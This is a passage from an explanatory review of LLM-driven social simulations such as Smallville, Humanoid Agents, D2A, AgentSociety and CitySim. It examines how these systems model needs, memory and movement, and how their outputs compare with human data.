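The interviews measured what characters said they would do. Asked what he would do if he saw a fire in the street, Klaus replied that he would find its source, alert the fire department or the police, and help anyone in danger. This is a good answer, but almost any language model could give it without a memory or a simulated town. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) criticizes tests of generative agents more generally for rewarding the plausibility of each response and ignoring whether the agent stays consistent across situations.

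In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) adapted Smallville into a town with streets, traffic lights and police officers, then simulated a fire in the kitchen of Hobbs Cafe while eight characters were at a gathering there. The escape route crossed a junction with a red light. For comparison, they also ran characters with Park and colleagues' original design on GPT-4o, a newer model than Smallville's. Some of these kept chatting while the kitchen burned, and others queued at the red light. The comparison characters broke a traffic rule on only 12% of the occasions when the fire gave them reason to.

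Yehia and colleagues trace this to the importance score. The original prompt's examples of a 10 are personal milestones, so the model scored events by how much they matter in a person's social life. On average it gave the fire a score equivalent to 29 out of 100, about the same as a red traffic light. The fire went into the characters' memories, but its score was too low to change their plans for the day.

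PAVE adds a separate procedure for deciding when to break a rule. The program first lists any hazards with their distance and severity, what other people are doing, and how far away the nearest authority is. The model then scores the risk of breaking the rule, the benefit, what others are doing, what others would think right, and legitimacy, each from 1 to 100. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative exists. The model sets a legitimacy threshold for each character from its persona, higher for cautious people. If legitimacy falls below that threshold, the character must obey, whatever the other scores are. In one example, a character's legitimacy score for crossing against the light was 78 during the fire and 18 at the same junction the next day, when the character obeyed the signal.

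With this procedure on GPT-4o, the characters in the café broke the relevant traffic rule 81% of the time during the fire and broke unrelated rules 2% of the time, compared with 31% for the original design. They followed a police officer's instructions 94% of the time, compared with 16%. When a scripted pedestrian jaywalked in front of characters who were late for a meeting, 4% followed, compared with 58% under the original design. Removing the legitimacy threshold raised the 4% to 39%, so the threshold accounts for much of the difference.

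The comparison favours PAVE in some ways. The town's program gave PAVE the fire's severity, starting at 95 out of 100, while agents in the original design had to judge the fire from a description. The researchers also wrote the rules and the tests around the behaviour they wanted. Thirty people rated PAVE's output at 5.78 on a seven-point scale and the original design's at 3.42, but they too judged excerpts against statements about PAVE's own four stages. The original design's failure is the more useful finding, because it shows that a model able to describe the right response to a fire may still wait at a red light if the surrounding program classes the fire as a minor event.

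### The party at Hobbs Cafe

Park and colleagues also ran the full town for two days and interviewed agents only at the end. Before the run, they gave Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party from five to seven on 14 February, and Sam Moore the intention of running for mayor. No other agents knew about either plan.

Isabella invited friends and customers when she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria, a regular customer, agreed to help. Maria's description included a crush on Klaus, and that night she asked him to come with her and he accepted. At five the next day, five guests, including Maria and Klaus, arrived at the café.

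The researchers were looking for emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns that nobody had written into the prompts or rules. They had written the party's time and place into Isabella's memory and the crush into Maria's persona, but not the invitations, the decorating or Maria's date. To measure how news spread, they asked all twenty-five characters at the end whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. They then searched the memory streams of those who said yes for the conversation where they had heard the news, and found that none had made it up. The number of characters who knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party from one to thirteen.

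Many characters got to know each other during the two-day run. Park and colleagues asked every character whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a relationship when both said yes. The 25 characters could form 300 pairs. The share of pairs who knew each other, which the researchers call network density, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222. Of 453 answers about acquaintances, six (1.3%) were hallucinated.

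This is far below the error rate of 24.5% that Chu and colleagues later found for facts in one day's conversations, but the two figures measure different things. Knowing that Jennifer exists is much easier than remembering whether she is running for mayor. A relationship in this count can also be weak, since two characters who had met once in the park would qualify. By the end of the second day, most characters had met most of the others, which is better evidence that they start conversations readily than that they had become friends.

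The party was a modest success. Of the twelve characters who had heard about it from Isabella or somebody else, five attended. Stanford HAI wrote that "many" of the people Isabella invited turned up, which overstates this turnout. Three of the seven absentees gave a reason, such as Rajiv, who was busy with his upcoming show. The other four are perhaps the most informative cases. They remembered the party and said they were interested when asked, but never included it in their plans for the afternoon.

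Park and colleagues did not compare this attendance with turnout at real parties, so it is hard to say whether it is realistic. They set out to show that the agents could get through a series of steps, many of which could easily fail. Isabella had to remember to invite people, they had to remember the invitation, and some of them had to act on it at the right time.

### The host who rarely said no

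Living together also exposed mistakes that a short scene would hide. As characters learned about more places, they sometimes chose odd ones. Many had lunch at the café at first, but some discovered the bar and began going there at midday, although Park and colleagues had intended it for evenings. A single lunch at a bar is believable, so the mistake shows only when several characters make it a routine.

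Other mistakes came from rules that any resident would know but that nobody had written down for the characters. The shops closed at about five, but a few characters went in later. The college dorm's bathroom was for one person, but some characters entered while it was occupied, presumably because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. Park and colleagues suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom" in the map's description. That would probably fix this room, but someone would have to notice and write down each such rule, which is work that language models were supposed to save.

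The characters were also too polite. Mei Lin often greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him how good it had been to talk. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause, since a model trained to be helpful may play every character as a helpful person.

This had a stranger effect on Isabella, who began to take on other characters' interests. They kept suggesting ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused, even though the ideas had nothing to do with her own interests. After enough of these conversations, she replied to a question about English literature with "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" The same may have happened to Klaus, a sociology student. In his interview, he names local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature among the things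 that inspire him most.

Isabella's answer is consistent with her recent memories, which by then included plenty of talk about literature, but not with the persona she started with. People do pick up interests from their friends, so a change is not in itself a mistake. However, Isabella changed because she agreed with whoever was speaking, and if every character does this, their personalities will become more alike. Better memory would not help, because her memories preserve the interests she picks up this way.

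### Running the town again

The results of the two-day run all come from a single simulation on one 2023 model. A second run might have ended with two guests or ten. Park and colleagues recommend trying other models and longer periods.

In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the town three times on GPT-4.1-mini, a newer and cheaper model. Isabella's party drew eight, six and eight guests, and thirteen, twelve and thirteen characters knew about it just before it began. The news therefore spread almost exactly as widely as in the original, while attendance was somewhat higher than the five guests in the 2023 run. Ayesha Khan, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus, Maria and Sam came all three times, so the guest list seems to depend a good deal on who the characters are and whom they know at the start, and less on luck.

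Choi and colleagues also repaired the program, so this was not a strict replication. They had found that the model's replies often contained mistakes, which made the code fall back on preset actions such as visiting the park. Some park visits in a town like this may therefore result from errors. They required the model to reply in a fixed format and to reason before answering. The original program asked the model whether an agent should start a conversation, and the yes-or-no answer was very sensitive to small changes in wording. They replaced it with a score from 0 to 10 that set the probability of starting one, so a score of 7 meant a 70% chance.

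Choi and colleagues also changed the interviews. The original program retrieved a limited set of memories, summarised them and gave the model the summary, which often left out important information. Choi and colleagues put up to 1,000 memories directly into the prompt, which newer models can handle, and found the answers much more accurate. Some of the forgetfulness that Park and colleagues saw may therefore have come from how they ran the interviews.

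The new runs tested how the town responds to disease. In three parallel runs, the characters read a newspaper article about swine flu the night before the party. Isabella postponed the party in two of the three. On the planned evening, only one character came to the café in two runs, and two came in the other. The average number of conversations in town on the 14th fell from about 143 to 74. An article about type 2 diabetes, which isn't infectious, had no such effect, and seven guests came. When asked why they had stayed away, the characters named the flu, which was consistent with their behaviour.

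The characters clearly distinguished between the two illnesses, but the wording of the prompt steered them towards doing so. The flu article was followed by a statement that the news reminded the character that some neighbours had seemed unwell, and a question about how the news might affect the character's social interactions. The result shows that a piece of information can change a whole town's behaviour in a sensible way, but it would be stronger if the characters had been left to make the connection themselves.

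Other researchers have since run their simulations more than once. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes ten worlds with the same model and identical starting personas, memories and schedules. The researchers fixed no random seeds, so the worlds could differ only through chance in the model's wording and the timing of the characters' turns. A pattern that appears in all ten is therefore unlikely to be an accident.

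But repetition doesn't show that the characters' inner workings produced the result. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the characters of eight published simulations, including Smallville, with simple models whose few parameters he fitted mainly to decisions by the language model DeepSeek. He argues that these models can reproduce a society's overall figures, though how well they do so depends chiefly on what each character perceives. If a model this simple can match the numbers of informed characters and party guests, those counts may be weak evidence for Smallville's architecture. Such a model can't produce Maria's invitation to Klaus or Isabella's decorating, which are the details that make the party believable to an observer.

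### A society with a thirty-line memory

Some simulated societies work with much less memory than Smallville's. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo, as Smallville did, but gave each character only a plain text log of the last thirty actions it had been involved in, with no memory scoring or reflection. Nine characters each started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day a character could farm, trade, donate or rob somebody. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede, and a victim who conceded had to obey the robber from then on in exchange for protection.

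Dai and colleagues tested whether the characters would escape a war of all against all by submitting to a single ruler, as the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued people do. In all four runs with the standard settings, everybody ended up under one character. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before this point to 4% afterwards. Farming and trade increased, but no character ever donated anything.

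Even with memory this simple, societies whose characters remembered more tended to reach a single ruler sooner. When Dai and colleagues cut the log to one day, societies took more than 90 days on average, compared with 21 in the standard run that they chart, and some did not reach one. Characters who forgot their defeats kept fighting until they ran out of resources.

A short log was enough here partly because the characters had little to remember. A character choosing among four actions needs to know who has beaten it recently, whereas Maria has to remember a party, a friend who needs help decorating and a crush. The rules also did much to produce a single ruler. Conceding was permanent, and when a ruler conceded to somebody stronger, its subordinates went with it, so each new submission brought the society closer to one ruler and no later decision could undo it. The prompt also contributed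 to the early violence, because it included a rule that any character with less than one unit of food would rob as its next action.

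## Humanoid Agents: characters with needs, moods and friendships

People often change their plans for the day because they are hungry or slept badly. Smallville's characters could change theirs only in response to events around them. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) keeps Smallville's way of planning, runs it on ChatGPT 3.5, and gives each character needs, a mood and a measure of how close it feels to each of the others.

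The five needs are fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each is a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully satisfied, much like the meters in The Sims. A character wakes up with energy at 10 and the other four at 5. Its mood is one of seven: neutral (the default), happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised or disgusted. Its closeness to each other character runs from 0 to 30 and usually starts at 5. The program labels anything below 5 distant, 5 to 9 rather close, 10 to 14 close, and 15 or more very close.

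### A hungry afternoon

The simulated day runs from six in the morning to midnight in fifteen-minute steps. After each step, the program asks the model a yes-or-no question about each need. For fullness, it asks whether the activity involved eating food; for energy, resting or having a break; and for fun, doing something enjoyable. A yes raises the need by one point, and a no gives it a set chance of losing one. Over five hours, the average loss is one point for fullness and health, four for social contact and fun, and five for energy.

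The program describes a need in words when it is at 3 or below, and a mood when it is not neutral. For fullness, 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 "hungry", 1 "very hungry" and 0 "extremely hungry". The program gives the model this description with the rest of the day's plan and asks whether the plan should change. If so, the model describes the change in one sentence, and the program then asks it to turn that sentence into a new plan.

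Suppose that John Lin, the pharmacist from Smallville, is too busy one day for breakfast or lunch. His fullness is 5 at six in the morning. At the average rate, it drops to 4 at eleven and to 3 at four in the afternoon. The next prompt describes him as slightly hungry and includes his plan to serve customers until six and have dinner at seven. The model suggests a snack at the counter, and the new plan has him eating a sandwich at 4:15 while he checks the stock. The model answers yes to the question about food, his fullness rises to 4, and the prompts stop mentioning hunger. Dinner lasts an hour, or four steps, and raises his fullness to 8.

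A biscuit would have raised John's fullness as much as the sandwich did, because any step that includes food adds one point. Hunger also develops slowly. If John had eaten nothing, his fullness would have reached 2 at nine in the evening, and he would have ended the eighteen-hour day merely "hungry". Wang, Chiu and Chiu chose these rates to suit how often their characters satisfied each need, so that the needs would affect behaviour, rather than taking them from measurements of people. Every character has the same rates, which they list as a limitation because some people get hungry or lonely sooner than others.

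### Is stocktaking fun?

The needs can guide a character sensibly only if the model answers the yes-or-no questions correctly. To check this, three volunteers answered the same questions about one day in the lives of John and his son Eddy. The day contained 144 activities, one per character every quarter of an hour. Wang, Chiu and Chiu compared the model's answers with the volunteers' majority vote.

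Humanoid Agents reports F1 scores of 0.97 for fullness, 0.86 for energy, 0.74 for social contact, 0.69 for health and 0.66 for fun. F1 usually measures how well a system finds the yes cases, but this version pools the yes and no answers, so each score is the share of activities on which the model and the volunteers agreed.

A score of 0.69 is worse than it may sound. The model counted 34% of activities as good for the character's health, and the volunteers only 4.9%. That is 49 activities against 7, and the scores imply that only 6 were on both lists. For fun, the model counted 44.4% and the volunteers 10.4%. A program that always answered no would have agreed with the volunteers on 95% of the activities for health and 90% for fun, beating the model on both.

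Many of the mistakes involve work. John hands out medicine to customers, and the model classified this as improving his own health. It classified both helping regular customers and Eddy getting feedback from a professor as enjoyable. It also classified organising the shop's counter as social contact, although the description mentioned nobody else.

Such errors affect what the characters do next. The model labels almost half of John's and Eddy's quarter-hours as adding a point of fun, which more than makes up for the points they lose in between. With the volunteers' labels, their fun would fall by about five points over the day, leaving both extremely bored by midnight unless they changed their plans. The rate at which fun falls therefore suits the model's labels, which can count stocktaking as fun.

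### Starting the day at zero

Wang, Chiu and Chiu tested whether needs affect behaviour by setting one need to 0 at the start of a day and measuring how much time the character then spent on activities that satisfy it. The eight characters were John, Eddy and six from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The last column of the table converts their percentages into rough hours.

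| Need set to 0 | Time spent on it on a normal day | Average change | Change in hours (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.75 hours | +156% | +4.3 |
| Energy | 5.75 hours | +56% | +3.2 |
| Fullness | 2.75 hours | +35% | +1.0 |
| Social contact | 8.75 hours | +12% | +1.0 |
| Fun | 11 hours | −9% | −1.0 |

Characters who woke up unwell looked for medical help, and tired ones rested more. Since only one number differed at the start, this is fairly good evidence that a need can change a character's plan. These are averages, though, and individual characters varied a lot. Rachel from *Friends* started one day extremely hungry and spent 45% less time eating than usual, and Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* rested 39% less when he was extremely tired. Each character had only one day per condition, so chance may explain some of these differences.

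Time spent on fun and social contact barely changed, partly because the characters already spent so much of the day on them. (One activity can serve several needs, so the hours add up to more than eighteen.) A bored character soon does something the model counts as fun anyway. At the normal rate, fun would rise from 0 to above the threshold of 3 in about two hours, while health would take about nine. Boredom therefore ends before it can change much of the day, and obligations such as Penny's job at the Cheesecake Factory take over.

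Percentages also exaggerate the contrast between needs. The characters spend little time eating and much more with other people, so a 35% increase in the first and a 12% increase in the second both come to about an hour. Loneliness therefore changed the day about as much as hunger did. Wang, Chiu and Chiu connect their results with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory that people satisfy bodily needs before higher ones. But the order in the table depends heavily on how much time the characters normally spend on each need and on how fast that need falls, which the designers set themselves.

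### Anger, small talk and a distant father

Moods were harder to test because they passed quickly. A character who woke up sad could be neutral after washing. Wang, Chiu and Chiu therefore fixed the mood for a whole day and counted the 15-minute activities that expressed it. Anger added 15 such activities, sadness and fear 10 each, disgust 4 and surprise 1. Angry characters went for a run, and sad ones sought support from a trusted friend. Fixing the mood at happy reduced happy activities by 3, as Joey, the actor in *Friends*, spent more time practising acting instead.

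After each conversation, the model classifies whether each character enjoyed it, and that character's closeness to the other rises or falls by one point. Five pleasant conversations turn "rather close" into "close". In the *Friends* world, distant characters exchanged an average of 6.8 lines per conversation, close ones 8.2 and very close ones 7.2. Wang, Chiu and Chiu compare the drop among very close characters to the way people feel less need for polite talk once they know each other very well.

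The tone hardly changed with closeness. The model rated at least 88.9% of lines as positive in every condition, so Smallville's excessive politeness seems to have persisted despite the added needs, moods and friendships. The lowest figure came from John and Eddy when their closeness was 0, and the designers suggest that a distant father and son may argue more. Their averages imply that three of about 27 lines were not rated positive in that condition, compared with two of 29 when the pair were rather close.

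### Alice's eleven desires

In Humanoid Agents, a need can only interrupt a plan. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the plan and has the agent choose each activity based on its needs. The main test of this system, the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A), puts one character, Alice, in a locked house with four well-stocked rooms and gives her no set task.

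Alice has eleven desires, each scored from 0 to 10. Hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort and health concern her body, and the others are safety, social connection, joy, passion and spiritual satisfaction. For a party in Central Park, the designers added recognition, control and superiority. Her persona sets a target for each desire. For example, the target for social connection is 9 if she is extremely sociable and 7 if slightly sociable. Her persona also sets how quickly each value falls, whereas in Humanoid Agents the rate was the same for everybody.

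At each step, the model turns the numbers into sentences. When Alice's satiety is 2, the prompt describes her as nearly starved, weak and unable to concentrate. The model then proposes three activities, predicts how each would affect her desires, and chooses the best. If she makes and eats a light meal, the model may raise her satiety from 2 to 8.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents running on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. ReAct reasons before each action. BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks in order of priority. LLMob works out a person's motives from the persona and plans accordingly. None of the three could see the desire values. GPT-4o then read two sequences of activities at a time and decided which was more human-like, considering whether each was natural, coherent and plausible. It preferred D2A to ReAct in 85% of comparisons, to LLMob in 72% and to BabyAGI in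 66%. (The chart's caption has the axes the wrong way round, which would make D2A the loser each time.)

This result is mostly about believability, as judged by a model rather than by 100 human viewers as in Smallville. The designers compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of eight people on each of 19 pairs of sequences. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on all eleven pairs where more than three-quarters of the people preferred the same sequence, and on four of the five where the majority was smaller. People were evenly split on the other three. GPT-4o therefore looks reliable on easy cases, but 19 pairs are too few to say much about close ones.

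The designers also measured dissatisfaction, the total amount by which Alice's desires fall short of their targets. A desire at 6 with a target of 9 adds 3, and one above its target adds nothing. When desires started at random values, D2A reduced dissatisfaction much more than the other agents, as expected, since only D2A knew what Alice wanted. When every desire started at 5, its advantage was no longer significant. Three people also wrote twelve-step mornings for the same house. Their mornings reduced dissatisfaction the most, and D2A's came closest to them. But the model estimated how much each activity satisfied Alice's desires, so this shows only that ordinary mornings score well on the model's own estimates.

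Adding a component that planned several hours ahead made D2A slightly worse at satisfying its desires, apparently because it stuck to the plan. Like a character in The Sims, Alice doesn't need a plan to avoid eating lunch twice, because her satiety level records that she has eaten, though not what she ate or with whom.

### Hunger as a formula

Humanoid Agents and D2A leave it to chance when a need falls. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, give hunger and fatigue a formula based on drive-reduction theory, an older psychological theory in which unmet needs build up until some action relieves them:

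need now = the smaller of (maximum) and (previous need + natural increase − amount just satisfied)

Here a high number means a strong need, the reverse of the scale in Humanoid Agents. In an invented example, a character's hunger starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 an hour, reaching 0.6 after four hours. If the character then eats a meal that reduces hunger by 0.5, its hunger an hour later is 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.15.

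Yan and colleagues argue that needs such as safety and belonging are too subjective to change on a timer. Instead, the model estimates how much events change them, given the character's persona and past experience. A rejection by a friend, for example, might raise the need for company. But in their published prompts, the model also estimates a character's starting hunger from its age and health, the time and the weather, and the sample update after a social event changes hunger too. So hunger depends on the model's guesses even though it has a formula.

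Once a need such as hunger becomes active, the model lists actions that could satisfy it and scores each for how much the character likes it, whether others would approve, and how easy it is. In one sample, cooking at home scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and ordering a delivery scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, cooking totals 2.4 and delivery 2.0, so the model chooses cooking.

Unlike the designers of the other two systems, Yan and colleagues compared their characters with real people, using the recorded movements of 159 people in Beijing over a week. The error in how far characters ranged was 0.023 with needs and 0.371 without them. The error in the number of places visited in a day was 0.038 with needs and 0.433 without them. This is evidence that needs made the characters' movements more realistic. But Act2Loc, an earlier movement model that combines machine learning with mechanistic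 rules, had errors of 0.024 and 0.042 on the same measures, so needs weren't the only way to reproduce these patterns. The movement records also don't include when people were hungry, so the test can't establish whether the formula describes human hunger.

### When zero switches a character off

In Humanoid Agents, a character with fullness at 0 is extremely hungry, and nothing worse happens to it. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave zero a consequence. Their agents are five small language models that live through thirty simulated days with no town and hardly any persona. Each day an agent can try to answer an exam question for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, give energy to another agent, or do nothing. Everything it writes, including its reasoning, uses up energy:

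cost = 0.015 × tokens written × √(size of the model)

Size here is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model of size 4 uses 120 units of energy to write 4,000 tokens, and a model of size 9 uses 180. An agent whose energy reaches zero stops until somebody donates to it.

Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times. When the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all thirty days in every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 days on average. No agent donated. The largest model spent about 451 units a day and earned back only 0.38 for each unit spent, so the threat of being switched off did not make it thrifty enough to survive.

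The researchers then changed the goal to maximising the agents' combined energy. One of the small models gave energy away in 29% of its actions, mostly to keep the larger ones running, and ran out itself in two of the five runs. The larger models lasted longer, 19 and 10 days, but every agent used more energy than it earned. When the researchers stopped deducting extra energy for size, no agent ran out or donated any, whichever goal it had.

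The rule about running out of energy was the same under both goals, but changing one instruction changed whether a model would give away energy it needed. Even the wish to survive came from the prompt, which described staying active as every agent's main motivation. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" as an analogy and don't mean to imply that their agents are alive.

### Does a number in a prompt motivate anything?

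In The Sims, a character's hunger score is used directly to calculate its next action. Humanoid Agents and D2A first convert the score into a phrase, and the language model then predicts what a person described that way would do. Critics doubt that this counts as motivation.

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, object that D2A's desires remain "text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". This is not quite fair, because D2A stores its values from one step to the next and compares them with targets. But they are right that the shortfall can influence Alice only through a description. The same model writes the description, proposes the activities, chooses one, and estimates how much it helped. Their program would calculate urges from the deficits, giving large ones disproportionate weight, and use the urges to set qualities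 such as arousal and focus before the agent interprets what is happening. They call their concern "architectural rather than metaphysical", meaning that they want a motivational state engineers can inspect and take no position on whether the agent feels anything.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, think that agents driven by needs are too reactive. They argue that a hungry person in a messy room decides whether to eat or tidy up first according to what they value. Their system, ValuePlanner, weighs seven values, such as achievement and pleasure, and a conventional planning program works out the steps. A model judge scored how well each agent's day served its values. ValuePlanner averaged 17.08, D2A averaged 11.91, and Plan-and-Solve, which makes a single plan at the start and has no desires, got 11.80.

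The result is unfavourable for D2A, but the test suits ValuePlanner because it measures the seven values ValuePlanner was built to pursue. The scores also varied a lot between scenarios. ValuePlanner still takes needs into account. For example, its exhausted high achiever sleeps before working on any achievement. Yizhou Wang, one of D2A's designers, is also an author of this paper.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had already argued that a character needs a description in words to understand its own state, because language models often handle raw numbers badly. When they removed the descriptions, D2A satisfied its desires more slowly. They also argue that desires let a character find something to do without anybody setting it a task. On this view, a desire is whatever reliably moves a character towards some activities and away from others, even if it does so through a sentence. The experiments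 support this view to the extent that changing the number often changes the plan.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish a system that can keep itself going from one whose actions are authentic, meaning that they grow out of what it has experienced and learned as an individual. By this standard, Alice is self-driven because she can keep herself busy all day without instructions. Her actions are not authentic, though, because the program pairs her traits with random degrees such as "slightly" and "extremely" and uses a fixed table to turn these into the desires she pursues.

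Describing a person's motives to a model may not make it choose as that person would. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room full of everyday objects and to invent tasks for themselves. People who valued openness to change came up with tasks that other people rated as more novel and more fun. GPT-4o did the same exercise with each person's values and thinking style in its prompt, but its tasks did not show this pattern. Mental and artistic tasks made up 74% of its answers. Relaxing and household activities made up 5%, compared with 32% for the people.

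A language model may do better at simulating needs such as hunger over a day in a town than at simulating values in a single exercise. Testing this would require recording when real people get hungry, tired or lonely and what they do about it, then comparing the characters with them. Wang, Chen and colleagues plan to collect more data on human behaviour.

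## Simulated people checked against data from real ones

Nobody has recorded what twenty-five residents of a real Smallville did over two days, so researchers can't check whether the simulated town as a whole is realistic. They have, however, compared language-model agents with narrower records of real people: GPS and phone data on where they go, surveys of what they say about themselves, and laboratory games that show how they treat each other when points or money are at stake.

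### From a need to a trip

Researchers at Tsinghua University built AgentSociety to run more than 10,000 agents on a city map. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, describe a chain that leads from a need to a plan and from the plan to a trip. When an agent is hungry, the language model plans a meal, chooses a type of place, such as a restaurant, and decides how far the agent will go, perhaps no more than a kilometre in heavy rain. A formula known as a gravity model then picks the restaurant:

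probability of choosing place j = (Sj / Dj^β) / (the sum of S / D^β over all the candidate places)

Here S is a place's attractiveness, D is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance deters the agent. With β at 2, an agent choosing between two equally attractive restaurants 1 km and 2 km away goes to the nearer one 80% of the time. Using a formula for this last choice saves computing, and gravity models already describe human travel fairly well.

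*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) extends AgentSociety with habits, beliefs about places and long-term goals. The language model first fills an agent's day with sleep and work, then adds meals and washing. When the agent reaches a remaining gap, the model proposes three activities and picks the one it predicts will satisfy the agent most. Once a month the model revises the agent's goals, taking into account the agent's finances, how well it has met its needs, and whether it has seen fewer than three people in the past week.

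After each visit, the model rates the place from 0 to 1 for price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience, and the program blends the rating with the agent's earlier belief. If an agent starts with a neutral belief of 0.5 about a café and the model rates its first visit 0.9, the belief rises to about 0.72. It then drifts slowly back towards 0.5, as if the agent were forgetting.

These beliefs feed into the gravity model, but the published formula makes a place's weight fall faster with distance the more the agent likes it. The formula raises distance to the power 1 + 2(b − 0.5), where b is the agent's overall opinion of the place. If distances are in kilometres, a café 5 km away with an opinion of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.05, and a neutral café next door to it gets 0.10. The agent would be twice as likely to choose the one it likes less. This may only be a misprint, but CitySim's code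 isn't public, so the formula can't be checked against it.

Bougie and Watanabe used their system, CitySim, to simulate 1,000 people in Tokyo. The agents divided their days among work, housework, sleep and other activities in proportions close to those in Japan's 2021 time-use survey, and their travel peaked at about the right hours. Bougie and Watanabe also had GPT-4o compare daily routines from different systems, and it most often picked CitySim's. They admit that this comparison is circular, since GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, wrote the routines.

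In another, harder test, agents with the profiles of real survey respondents lived through three simulated weeks and then answered a well-being questionnaire, which sorted them into five classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, CitySim scored 0.36, Humanoid Agents' design 0.22 and Smallville's 0.19. Random guessing would score roughly 0.2, and a conventional prediction program working from records of activities and locations scored 0.45.

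### Five hundred Parisians and their doubles

None of these tests followed individual journeys. Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, did so for both simulators, after rebuilding CitySim inside AgentSociety from its published description. (Their version has the same odd exponent, which they describe as letting favourite places attract longer trips.)

Santos and colleagues' first set of records comes from 3,337 residents of Greater Paris, who carried GPS loggers for a week and gave the purpose of each trip. The second covers 58,502 mobile-phone users in Shanghai over ten days, with at most one location per hour and no trip purposes. Simulating everybody would have cost too much, so they chose 504 people in Paris and 500 in Shanghai who had a stable home and workplace, and used those two locations to set up each agent. They ran each simulation three times on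 Qwen-2.5-32B, the model that AgentSociety's designers recommend.

The researchers also drew a second group of 500 real people from the Shanghai data. Two groups of real people never travel in exactly the same way, so the difference between them shows how much mismatch to expect from chance. A simulator that matched the first group as closely as the second group did would have done as well as could be expected.

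The main measure is the Wasserstein distance. For trip lengths, one can think of it as sorting the real and simulated trips from shortest to longest, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences. If the real trips are 1, 3 and 8 km long and the simulated ones 2, 6 and 20 km, the differences are 1, 3 and 12 km, so the Wasserstein distance is about 5.3 km. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match. "Usual range" is how far the places a person visits lie from the centre of their movements.

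| Error in | Paris, AgentSociety | Paris, rebuilt CitySim | Shanghai, AgentSociety | Shanghai, rebuilt CitySim | Shanghai, second group of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Usual range (km) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of a stay (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |

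On trip length in Shanghai, AgentSociety's error was about eighteen times the difference between the two groups of real people, and the rebuilt CitySim's was about eight times that difference. CitySim was more accurate than AgentSociety on distance in most cases but much less accurate on time. Its error in the length of stays in Paris varied so much between the three runs that the average means little, but in Shanghai it was consistently large.

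The simulated movement looked broadly right, though. Most trips were short and a few were long. Agents stayed within a limited area and went less often to places far from home. In Paris, AgentSociety's agents divided their visits among work, leisure and other purposes in nearly the right proportions, except that they shopped too little. Someone reading one agent's diary would probably find nothing wrong with it.

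The agents reproduced the order of activities less accurately than the overall proportions of each activity. Too many of their days consisted of trips between two places, usually home and work, and they made too few visits overall. AgentSociety's agents in Paris tended to go to the right districts, but in many districts the busiest time was three to twelve hours off.

Santos and colleagues also report that the simulators reproduced few of the actual flows of people between districts. On the coarsest map grid in Shanghai, AgentSociety's flows overlapped with the real ones by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, and CitySim's by 0.054. With 500 people spread over a huge city, few make the same journey, so even the two groups of real people overlapped by only 0.297. AgentSociety therefore reached a little under half of the overlap possible in this test.

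Santos and colleagues trace many of the errors to the step where an agent chooses a place. In AgentSociety, a hungry agent could be sent anywhere on the map, however distant or unrelated to food. They fixed this in their version of CitySim, so some of its advantage in trip length probably comes from the fix rather than from beliefs or goals. The map was also poor, since more than 57% of the 223,149 "places" it listed in Greater Paris were benches, bicycle stands, waste baskets, recycling points and post boxes.

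CitySim's extra detail seems to have made some results worse. An agent with a hobby might look for a bird-spotting site when a simpler agent would have gone to a park. If the map had no such site, the agent could search repeatedly. Decisions took longer, and the agents spent more time at home. Some hardly left home all week, and the analysis classified them as having very regular routines.

The comparison itself has weaknesses. The rebuilt CitySim may differ from the original, and it ran on a different language model. Santos and colleagues switched off contact between agents, and their traffic program handled only car trips, although the Parisians also walked and took trains. Their runs lasted only ten days, so no agent reached the monthly revision of its goals. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from the test rather than the designs. But the gaps are large and appear in many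 measures, so these weaknesses alone seem unlikely to explain them.

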